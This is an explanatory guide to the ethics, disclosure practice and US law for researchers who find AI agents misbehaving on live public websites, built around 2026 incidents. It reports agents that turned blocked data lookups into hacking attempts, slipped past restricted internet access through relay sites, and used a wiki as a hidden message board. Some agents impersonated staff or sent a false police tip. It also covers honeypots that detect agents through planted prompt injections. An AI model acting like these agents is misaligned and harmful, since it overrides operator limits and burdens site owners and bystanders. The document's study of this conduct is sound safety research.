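# Ethics and disclosure for independent researchers who find AI agents misbehaving on live public systems

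## AI agents on live public systems and the people who study them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. In 2026 researchers outside the AI companies began to find traces of agents acting on public websites in ways the sites' operators had not agreed to. In one of the clearer cases, agents sent more than 200,000 requests on 17 June 2026 to a US Department of Education website that holds school statistics. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the filters on the site's database. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the requests months later in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent them. They told the department on 25 September and published on 30 September through Transluce, a nonprofit research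 lab. A department spokesperson said the requests had not affected its services.

A researcher who finds an AI agent misbehaving on a live public system has to decide how much further to look, whom to warn and when to publish. Software security's practices for making these decisions are the natural place to start, but they were developed for a different kind of finding.

### How a lookup task ends up in public records

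In *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues describe agents as systems that combine a language model's reasoning with tools, memory and web access. In practice, the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentaram invadir sites de governos* (2026) explains that any intermediate result can feed another decision. A refusal from a website is one such result. If a statistics portal blocks a request, a person might write to the agency or give up, but an agent whose run counts as a success only if it returns the requested figure may well try another way in.

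The requests to the Education Department fit a question from DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search tasks that Google published for testing AI systems. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who were victims of race-related harassment or bullying. It does not call for hacking. Cable and colleagues infer that someone was grading the agents on whether they could find obscure facts.

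*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), an earlier report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, traces one such escalation. On 6 March an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly but failed to get it. It then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and when that also failed, it sent its own code through a link-scanning site. By May and June, agents seeking similar data were trying to break into three public data providers, apparently without success.

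People disagree about how to describe this. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Mitchell, whom the magazine also interviewed, thinks that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. Mitchell was talking about systems that people had asked to hack, so the remark fits the cyber tests of 2026 better than the school statistics. Still, somebody chose the task, the tools and the internet connection in every case, and a warning is only useful if it reaches somebody who can change them.

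The traces are public because the agents got around their limits through sites that keep public records. In several cases the agents had only restricted internet access, which they could get past by using a relay service, a third-party site through which an agent sends requests to another site. urlquery.net fetches pages to check suspicious links, Arquivo.pt fetches them to preserve them, and anyone can search the records of both. Wikis also keep records. On DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki that had seen 20 edits in the previous decade, agents left messages for one another, and the software stored every edit longer than 64 characters. collusion.wiki could therefore recover about 18,000 posts, many of them from pages that no longer existed.

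These records have large gaps. Short edits are gone, some scans are private, and an agent that goes straight to a website leaves traces only in that website's logs. The Australian case suggests how much can be missing. Cable and colleagues found only a minor and apparently unsuccessful attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in the urlquery.net data, but on the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites.

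### The parties

The site operator, the person or body that runs the website an agent touches, wants the service to stay up, the data to stay intact, and someone to explain what happened. Some operators can do much more than others to achieve this. The Education Department had staff who could review its systems. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* recounts that Canada's national cyber security centre could respond on behalf of the federal archive that agents had probed. DseWiki had a moderator, who noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, but the agents then made backup pages, SiliconANGLE reports. Agents can also create clerical work for operators. According to a New York Times report quoted in the blogger Simon Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,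 submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

Relay service operators have a different complaint. Traffic from AI agents uses capacity meant for other people, and because the requests come from the relay's address, the affected site may blame or block the relay. Relay operators may also hold the best evidence of the agents' behavior available outside the AI companies.

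The developer is the company that trained the model behind the agent, and the deployer is whoever set the agent running. Often one company is both. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its own agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data. The developer and deployer can also be different, so a researcher who has identified the model may still not know who was using it. When Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, the security firm Irregular was running the test, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also lists public benchmark runs on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models in which agents tried to get past registration and bot checks,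 with no known success.

Developers want to find out why a model behaved as it did, and they also want to limit the legal and commercial damage. A developer that also deploys the model holds the instructions, the transcripts and the model's written reasoning, which outsiders can see only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR then published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI says that it notifies organisations when it finds that their systems may have been affected, and that a notice does not by itself mean there was a security incident. It has not always told the public promptly. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before outside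 research made the matter public.

Bystanders take no part in the correspondence between researcher, operator and developer, so someone else has to consider their interests. Some are visitors whose details sit in the same logs as the agents' traffic. The site that hosts DseWiki publicly logs visitors' IP addresses, which is one reason the collusion.wiki researchers released an edited copy of the data. Others come into contact with an agent without knowing it. In one Anthropic evaluation, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), a Claude model found a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented tip. The message went to spam and never reached the investigation.

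Regulators want to know about serious events that companies might prefer not to disclose. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argues that reporting should be mandatory because companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 US states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Inc. Russia reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing at least 80 incidents. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state says the company acknowledged that number in an internal investigation. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

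Among the researchers who study these agents, Transluce gives its purpose as more transparency and accountability for unexpected or undesired agent behaviour. Many others are volunteers, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding new sites within days of the first report on the wiki. Researchers also have an interest in being first with a striking find, which can conflict with checking it carefully or giving a quiet warning.

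### Ordinary coordinated disclosure, and four differences

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling those who can fix a problem, then publishing after an agreed or announced delay. Usually, someone who finds a software flaw reports it to the vendor or to the volunteers who maintain the code. They write and release a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. The delay keeps attackers from getting instructions for exploiting the flaw while users are still exposed, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to act on the report.

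AI companies both send and receive reports of security flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic aims to send reports that a human has reviewed, with suggested fixes where it can, at a pace maintainers can manage. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is addressed to good-faith researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems. Many site operators also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states what testing they permit and how to report a flaw. Some add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research within stated limits.

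All of this deals with vulnerabilities, but 200,000 requests to a statistics site are conduct, and not obviously a vulnerability in anything. A vendor can usually confirm a bug by reproducing it, whoever reported it. A claim that somebody's agents did something to a particular site on a particular day depends on attribution, which is the judgement, with a stated confidence, of which model and which deployer produced the activity. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sees the legal questions moving the same way, towards how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. Often the researcher has also found an ordinary flaw, for instance in the closed test environment that let the agents out, and can report that part through the usual channel.

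Fault and harm also fall on different parties. Ordinarily, one private message reaches the people who made the flaw and can fix it. Here, the developer or deployer is responsible for the agents, while the site operator bears the load and the risk. The operator can block traffic and check its systems, but only the deployer can stop the run. The researcher therefore has at least two parties to tell, or three if the traffic went through a relay service, and one of them may be unknown. For example, Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts on Library and Archives Canada to OpenAI or anyone else.

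When the problem is an agent's conduct, there may be no patch to wait for. The company has to change how it trains, confines or monitors its models, and an outsider can rarely confirm that it has. A software fix, by contrast, has a release date, and the finder can test whether it works. The Education Department, where the attempt had failed, had no known vulnerability to fix. Delaying publication can still be worthwhile because an operator needs time to go through its logs, but there is no set length for the delay.

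The activity may still be going on. The urlquery.net records ran to 16 September, one week before their publication. In software security, finders tend to shorten the delay before publication when attackers are already using a flaw. Here, unusually, a single company might be able to end the activity soon after hearing about it. On DseWiki the agents' activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, and the collusion.wiki researchers think the company probably stepped in. This is a strong reason to warn the company privately and quickly, but it is less clear that it is also a reason to publish quickly.

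### Finding an agent and running one

A researcher who finds someone else's agent did not cause the traffic and has to work from incomplete evidence. Running an agent makes a researcher a deployer, even if the purpose is scientific, with the same obligations to the site operator as any company that deploys one.

In the clearest case, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, told about 40 agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and on 20 October the agents began probing Epoch's live website. In three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, they made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and sent its staff 487 messages, sometimes posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts,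 and told Epoch the next morning. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* notes that the company has since admitted that it did not ask Epoch beforehand.

Unlike a finder, Trajectory Labs knew the agents' instructions, had the transcripts, and could switch the agents off. It says the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* points out that Epoch has not independently verified this. Trajectory Labs did not have permission, which is hardly an issue for somebody reading a public archive. Government testers can end up in the same position, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with the July test runs that its *Incident Report* discloses and Willison (2026) excerpts.

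The two roles can overlap. A finder who sends a few requests to the affected site to check a suspicion has begun testing a live system. Epoch, a site operator, became something like a researcher in an afternoon when it opened a message line for the agents and watched what they wrote.

### The main cases of 2026

Where the date of the activity itself is unclear, the table gives the date on which the developer disclosed it.

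| Date in 2026 | Site or service | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 March | urlquery.net | Agents sent complex data requests through the link scanner | Cable and colleagues |
| May | Three companies | Gemini entered their systems during a test by Irregular | TechSpot |
| 5 May–18 June | RubyGems, a public library of code packages | Agents hacked the service | Cable and colleagues |
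| 24 May–22 June | DseWiki | Agents used the wiki as a message board | collusion.wiki |
| 25–28 May | University of New Mexico digital library; Data USA | Hacking attempts during data lookups, apparently unsuccessful | Cable and colleagues |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | 899 requests, 13 of them apparently failed attacks | Cable and colleagues |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | More than 200,000 requests and a failed hacking attempt | Cable and colleagues |
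| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Hacking attempt during a data lookup | Cable and colleagues |
| 9–13 July | Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack | METR; dates from Cable and colleagues |
| 25–28 July | Outside people and organisations | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 UK government test attempts | Willison |
| 30 July (disclosure) | Two websites and a security company | Anthropic models broke in during testing | SiliconANGLE; date from Lowenstein Sandler |
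| 25 September (disclosure) | Securities and Exchange Commission; Census Bureau | OpenAI agents accessed public data in unexpected ways | Global News |
| 9 October (disclosure) | State Department; a police tip form | Anthropic agents submitted visa forms and a false tip | Willison; Exame |
| 20 October–2 November | Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs' agents probed the live site until the company halted its tests | TecnoAndroid; Geekweek |

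## Choosing how to observe, and whose consent is needed

Researchers pieced together much of what the public knows about the 2026 cases from existing records. Reading such records is passive observation, in which the researcher sends nothing to the affected site or to the agents. Active testing means sending requests to a live system, or running an agent on it, to see what happens. Several methods fall between the two. The more a method intrudes on other people's services, the more of those people have a claim to be asked for consent first.

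### From reading records to running agents

Public logs and archives are the least intrusive source, because reading them doesn't affect what the agents did. They can show what an agent requested or wrote, when, and how it changed its approach after a refusal. They are much weaker evidence of motive, since they leave out the model's written reasoning. They also have gaps, so they can't establish that nothing worse happened.

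A researcher doesn't ordinarily need an operator's consent to read what the operator publishes, though the site's terms may limit bulk copying. The risk falls on people who appear in the records. To find out when OpenAI learned of the wiki, the collusion.wiki researchers traced page views to 13 internet addresses registered to the company, and to 42 more that they ascribed to its employees. The traced views are important evidence about the company, but they also show what particular people were reading at work, and none of those people had agreed to take part in a study. Reporting the total seems defensible only because it describes the company's conduct and identifies no individual.

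The next step up is to ask an operator for its logs. These cover the traffic that went straight to the site and can show how heavy the load was and whether an attempt worked. They may also help to identify the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lugoloobi and colleagues that told 14 models apart by the actions and timings a website records. The operator has to consent, but its visitors bear most of the risk because the logs contain their records too. It is better to ask for a narrow extract that the operator has already filtered than for a full copy, though even that request may burden a volunteer moderator.

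A decoy server, or honeypot, is a machine that a researcher sets up to attract intruders and record what they do. Because the researcher owns it, they usually need permission only from the hosting company. But an intruder who takes control of a badly isolated decoy can use it to attack other people's systems.

A researcher can interact with an agent on a live public system by sending it messages, giving it false information or obstructing it. This can show cause and effect, which existing records rarely do. But the interaction happens on someone else's site, and the agent's response may affect people the researcher doesn't know about. The researcher therefore needs permission from both the site operator and the deployer, who is often unknown.

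Researchers can learn the most by running their own agents on someone else's site, because they know the instructions and can vary them. This method also poses the most risk to others, since it can use up the site's capacity and its staff's time and disrupt users' access. The operator has to agree beforehand, and the agreement should include load limits and a stop rule, which is a preset condition for ending the test immediately. Trajectory Labs had no such agreement with Epoch. Researchers can often answer the same question on a private copy of the site, without involving anyone else.

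### What decoy servers have found

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to count AI agents among ordinary hackers. Reworr and Volkov worked at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. They adapted a standard decoy for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, and deployed it at ten internet addresses in various countries. They gave some of these sensitive-looking domain names and made sure that search engines popular with hackers listed them.

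An intruder then had to pass two tests. The first used prompt injection, which means planting text that gets a language model to follow new instructions. The researchers hid this text in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. A scripted bot can't understand such text, but a person can, so the second test was reply time. The researchers' own agents had typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a quick reply suggested an AI agent only if the intruder had also understood the text.

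In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and 8 potential agents. Passing the injection test was enough to count as "potential". One of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which looked more like a person playing along. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers* gives an earlier count in which only one of seven potential agents had passed both tests. By December 2025 the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones.

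Such low counts could mean that agents were rare or that the test missed them. Reworr and Volkov list the novelty of their detection methods among the study's limitations, and newer evidence makes missed agents a more serious worry. Pasquini and colleagues, who include Reworr, compared planted instructions with a decoy service that asks for information as a normal condition of access. Five models attacked each version of the decoy three times. The models gave their real names in 14 of 15 runs with the access condition and in none of the 30 with planted instructions. They often responded to the planted instructions, but with blanks or false names.

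In a larger set of lab attacks, the new method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. A small deployment on the open internet has also recorded real attacks, including one that the researchers attribute to a DeepSeek model, but they call such findings sparse and give no total. It is too early to use the method to estimate how common agents are.

Decoys may also become less useful as agents learn to recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19% without them. However, the security vendor Horizon3.ai concludes in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. It draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human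 security testers.

All these decoys are aimed at agents that somebody has told to attack. An agent looking for school statistics has no reason to log in to a poorly protected server, so a network of SSH decoys would probably have missed most of the 2026 cases. A decoy inside a real website, like the one Epoch set up, is more likely to catch such an agent, but the site operator has to decide whether to install it.

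### The Menlo principles

The best-known ethical framework for this kind of work, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), is older than AI agents. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 US guide to medical and behavioural research, for research on computers and networks. It keeps the Belmont Report's three principles and adds a fourth.

Respect for persons means that people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent. It also covers people the research affects even though they are not its targets. In agent research, these are often the people who matter most, such as the moderator who deletes an agent's posts, the employee who answers its emails, or the reader who mistakes it for a person. A research plan that lists only the website as the thing under study omits them.

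Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing probable harms against probable benefits for everyone concerned. Only benefits to society count, so a striking publication does not justify putting a site at risk. As part of beneficence, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also recommend preparing a list of people to notify if something goes wrong. A researcher who runs agents would therefore need to know, before sending the first request, how to reach the site operator at night.

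Justice concerns who carries the burden of research. Researchers should not choose a population merely because it is convenient, and small volunteer sites are convenient because they often have open records, few defences and no lawyers. Picking a wiki similar to DseWiki for an experiment because nobody there is likely to object would be unfair in a way that reading about agents already on DseWiki is not. Choosing an operator who is willing and understands the technical risks is fine, even if the sample is less representative.

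The principle of respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check which laws and agreements apply, be open about their methods and answer for what they did. Someone studying agents can act on this by writing down, before starting, why a less intrusive method would not be enough, and publishing that reasoning with the results. The legal limits need separate consideration, because even an ethically sound study can break the law.

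The framework is voluntary. EPIC (2012), a privacy organisation, objected that such principles are unenforceable and give individuals few rights. It urged the Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the report, to follow federal privacy laws instead. This objection is a good reason not to treat the principles as a substitute for law, but they are still useful to independent researchers, who may have no other standard for judging their plans.

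### When an operator's permission is enough

Informed consent requires that people understand what the research involves, agree freely and can withdraw. Nobody can get this from every visitor to a public website. Under the US rules for federally funded research, as Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues set them out in 2012, an ethics board could waive consent if four conditions held:

- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
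- the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- where appropriate, the subjects get the relevant information afterwards.

Analysing an agent's old requests, with visitors' details removed, would probably meet all four conditions. Sending agents to a live site where they may write to staff is much harder to justify, because the risk is less predictable and a consenting site or a private copy may serve just as well. The practicability condition is also easy to apply too broadly. It fits a study of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers whose owners nobody can identify, an example from Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues. It fits less well when the researcher knows whom to ask and fears a refusal.

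An operator can sometimes consent on its users' behalf. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues accept this where asking each user is impractical, but want researchers to consider what users have authorised, for instance in the terms of service. An operator's permission also covers only its own service. The operator of a link scanner can let a researcher run agents through it, but can't consent to the resulting traffic on behalf of the sites it scans. Likewise, no website operator could have authorised the invented homicide tip that an Anthropic agent sent to the police.

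A review board may decide that a study has no human subjects, so the question of consent never arises. The 2012 rules defined a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. If the researcher is measuring how a website responds, the data are arguably about the website. Its administrator would then not be a subject, even if he spent a weekend cleaning up after the study. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues would have boards ask whether the research could harm people, even if people are not what it formally studies. They also warn that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt risky computing studies from review.

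A ruling that no human subjects are involved therefore leaves more questions open than it seems to. Many independent researchers have no ethics board to ask. A reasonable substitute is to have someone outside the project review a written plan, preferably someone who runs a similar site and knows the problems an unexpected flood of requests or messages can cause.

### Three disputed studies

Three studies from outside agent safety show what can happen when researchers decide for themselves that they don't need consent. All three involved deception, and the people affected did not know they were part of a study.

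In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether volunteers who review changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, would notice deliberately flawed ones. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes the Linux news site LWN, which counted five submissions from two accounts with false identities. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers, Lu, Wu and Pakki, say three were incorrect and none entered the code. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021) reports that the Linux Foundation's advisory board also concluded that no flawed code got in.

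The maintainers objected to being deceived and to having their time wasted. After the affair became public, they also had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions, including 190 patches that the researchers say had nothing to do with the experiment. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board's report thanked 85 developers for this work.

Lu, Wu and Pakki said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the flawed patches. They apologised and accepted that they should have found a way to consult the community. Their department later called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

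A warning would have ruined the test, but the researchers could have asked someone with authority over the project to approve it and keep it from the individual reviewers. Companies do this when they send their own staff fake phishing emails, as another reader pointed out under LWN's report. Readers there also disagreed about whether the study was human-subjects research. One thought the comparison with medical experiments made a trivial waste of time look like a serious ethics breach. Another, who had been among the first to complain about the study, replied that wasted time is also a harm, and that an academic group cannot be the judge of its own experiment on people.

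The Princeton-led study of 2021 is closer to what a researcher studying agents might do by accident. Jonathan Mayer's team emailed websites under invented names, asking how they handled requests for personal data under European and Californian privacy law and citing a legal deadline for replying. Some recipients who ran small personal sites took the message for a legal threat and worried about needing a lawyer. Princeton's ethics board had determined that this was not human-subjects research, because the questions were about websites' practices. Mayer defended the study's aim but apologised for the distress, stopped the emails and promised to delete the replies. An agent that writes to a site's staff can easily do the same kind of harm, and much faster.

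From late 2024 into early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some comments drew on a model's guesses about the person they were replying to, based on that person's posting history. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators heard about the experiment only afterwards and objected that members had not agreed to be experimented on.

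The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before it was posted, that the risk of AI persuasion made the study important, and that the study would not have worked if they had asked for consent. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

In all three cases, the researchers used secrecy to protect their findings, but it ended up making those findings largely unusable. The Minnesota team withdrew its paper, Princeton gave up its replies, and the Zurich team decided not to publish. Little of the public benefit arrived, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that benefit would have justified the deception.

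### Messaging, misleading or blocking an agent

A researcher who finds agents at work on a public page can usually write on it too, and could ask an agent who it is. But a single unverified answer is weak evidence. In lab attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, 7,854 of the 16,925 model names that agents gave were wrong, though the count is inflated because the decoys rejected many false names and asked again.

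The message also becomes part of the agent's input. On a shared page, it may reach many agents at once. The collusion.wiki researchers counted more than 3,700 names that agents had given themselves. After an outsider joins in, nobody can be sure which later posts the agents would have written anyway. This makes the record less reliable for everyone, including the developer trying to find out what went wrong.

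False information planted on a live site to mislead an agent can also mislead people, and the agent may see through it. In the planted-instruction tests by Pasquini and colleagues, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection while attacking. In 12 of the 21 runs where the machine's name had not already given the lab away, the text led the agent to call the machine a decoy or trap. The agents carried on attacking and told their operator what they had found. These agents had been told to attack, so agents doing ordinary lookups may react differently. Still, after a clumsy trick, the agent will probably continue and the deployer will learn that someone is watching. If the deployer is a company that would want to know, an email is a better way to tell it.

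Some countermeasures run code on the machine the attacker is using. Pasquini and colleagues regard these as a form of hack-back (a retaliatory break-in) and therefore not generally usable. An independent researcher should rule them out, both because of the legal risk and because the machine may belong to a cloud provider or to someone whose computer the attacker has hijacked.

Blocking is different because it may be what the site needs. Site operators are entitled to block traffic to their own services, and an observer can help by telling them which traffic to look for. Blocking doesn't always work. One of the backup pages on DseWiki had a name beginning with ZZZ because an agent had noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. A block could also push an agent towards a riskier method or a less protected site, since the hacking attempts that Cable and colleagues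 found followed failed lookups. Nobody knows how often this happens.

Stopping the agents at the source avoids much of this. The scanner traffic that Cable and colleagues studied collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which fits a deployer ending its runs better than two small sites each finding an effective block. So when agents are causing harm, an observer should save the public evidence, which may take only minutes, and then contact the operator and any likely deployer. He shouldn't delay the warning to collect more data, even if some evidence is lost as a result.

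If serious harm is under way and nobody answers, it might be defensible to post a short, truthful message asking the agents to stop, provided that the observer is allowed to post on that page and keeps a record of the message. It probably won't achieve much. Trajectory Labs' agents, for instance, had instructions never to give up.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Where to start | Permission needed | When to hold back |
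|---|---|---|---|
| The traces are already public | Read and copy the relevant records | Usually none, within the site's terms | Sharing the copy would expose visitors' personal data |
| The agent went straight to a website | Ask for a filtered extract of the logs | The site operator's | Agent traffic can't be separated from visitors' records |
| The aim is to study agents that attack servers | Set up an isolated decoy | The hosting company's | An intruder could use the decoy to reach other systems |
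| Agents are causing harm now | Save public evidence and alert the operator and likely deployer | None for the warning; blocking is up to the operator | The next step would mean interfering with the site or the agents oneself |
| The aim is to see how agents respond to messages or false information | Run one's own agents on a private copy of a site | For agents in the wild, the site operator's and the deployer's | The deployer is unknown, or other people could be misled |
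| The aim is to see how agents behave on a particular site | Use a private copy first | For the live site, the operator's prior agreement, plus outside review if people may be affected | The operator hasn't replied, or nobody will be watching the run |
| The study would fail if the people involved knew about it | Look for a design without deception | Someone with authority over the activity, plus independent ethics review | Nobody can properly approve it, or the people can't be told afterwards |

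## What the law and site policies allow

Most computer-misuse laws are older than AI agents, and they depend on whether somebody had permission to use a computer. A researcher can find out where they stand by asking these questions in order:

- Is the material public?
- If it isn't, what keeps people out: a password, a filter, or only a sentence in the terms of service?
- Has the site operator published a policy that permits this particular act?
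- Does the permission still hold if an AI agent does the work?
- Who could sue or prosecute anyway?

A researcher who only reads public archives can usually stop after the first question, though data-protection duties still apply to other people's details. Anyone who wants to send even one request to the affected site should go through all five.

### Public pages and closed gates

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The Act doesn't define "without authorization", and for decades courts disagreed about whether breaking an employer's rules or a website's terms could be a federal crime.

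The Supreme Court partly settled what counts as exceeding authorised access to a computer in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate for money in a police database that his job allowed him to use, though not for that purpose. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their reasons. The justices compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. A researcher's motive therefore can't turn permitted access into this crime, nor can a good motive authorise access to parts of a system that are off limits.

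The justices left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can be a contract or written policy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, addressed ordinary public pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). It found that a company collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not acting without authorisation, because a page that anyone can open has no gate. Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow that ruling. LinkedIn still won in the end. A trial judge found that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, and the case closed with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

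A request can also be illegal even when the page is public. The filters on the Education Department's database restricted access, and the agents tried to get past them. The CFAA punishes attempts as well as successes, and a person who deliberately sent the same request would have a hard time defending it on the grounds that the website was public. Another part of the Act punishes intentional damage, which includes making a system unavailable. A flood of individually harmless requests could qualify if the sender meant to cause disruption. An accidental overload is much less likely to be a crime, though the operator might still sue over the cost.

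### The federal promise not to prosecute

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must design the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

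Under the same policy, prosecutors should not treat breaking a website's terms of service as enough on its own for a criminal charge, for example when someone uses a pseudonym on a social network that forbids it. The policy also interprets "without authorization" narrowly. According to the National Law Review, prosecutors should consider the defendant's position at the time of the conduct, and should not bring the charge if anyone entitled to give permission had given it.

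This policy is valuable protection, but it is an instruction to prosecutors and doesn't change the statute. Federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against that advice. But a defendant can't rely on the policy as a defence in court, and the department can withdraw it. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and the states have their own computer-crime laws.

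The policy doesn't prevent civil suits either, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned researchers. A private plaintiff under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that. A short, unannounced test could therefore become expensive if the company thought it was under attack and hired outside investigators.

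### Federal agencies' policies as permission to test

A researcher who wants to test a federal website often has permission already. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), issued by CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, requires other civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. Each policy must list the systems it covers and the types of testing it allows or forbids. The agency must also promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and must treat that research as authorised. This is much stronger than a promise to be lenient, because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation.

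Agencies have to give this permission to the general public. They can't restrict it to US citizens or vetted researchers, and they have to accept anonymous reports. The directive gave them until September 2022 to bring every internet-accessible system into scope.

Many agencies run their sites on a commercial provider's systems, and they can't authorise tests on those systems unless the provider agrees. Under CISA's guidance, someone who comes across data from an excluded system while testing a permitted one can report it in good faith, but someone who knowingly tests an excluded system isn't acting in good faith. The directive doesn't apply to state governments, companies or foreign bodies, so it gives nobody permission to test the University of New Mexico's digital library or Arquivo.pt, although agents used or attacked both.

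None of the contents that the directive requires deal with automated tools. For a closer look at what a policy might allow an agent to do, the best guide is the standard wording in CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which agencies can adapt. It has no separate rule for automated tools or AI agents, but several of its general rules would be hard for an agent to keep:

- Researchers may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists.
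- They must stop testing and notify the agency once they have confirmed a flaw or come across sensitive data.
- They may not run tests that impair access to a system.
- They may not use social engineering, which means tricking people into helping.
- They should not submit large numbers of low-quality reports.

Trajectory Labs' agents, which sometimes posed as Epoch employees, would have broken the rule against social engineering. An agent told never to give up can't be relied on to stop at the first confirmed flaw. So an agency that follows the template authorises AI agents only if they are confined tightly enough to obey its rules. Individual agencies can add stricter rules, including bans on automated scanning, so researchers have to read each site's policy.

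### Is an agent's conduct a security flaw?

The federal charging policy and the agency policies protect research into security flaws. CISA's directive uses a standard definition of a vulnerability: a weakness in a system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that someone could exploit. Some of what happened in 2026 fits this definition easily, such as the flaws that let agents out of closed test environments.

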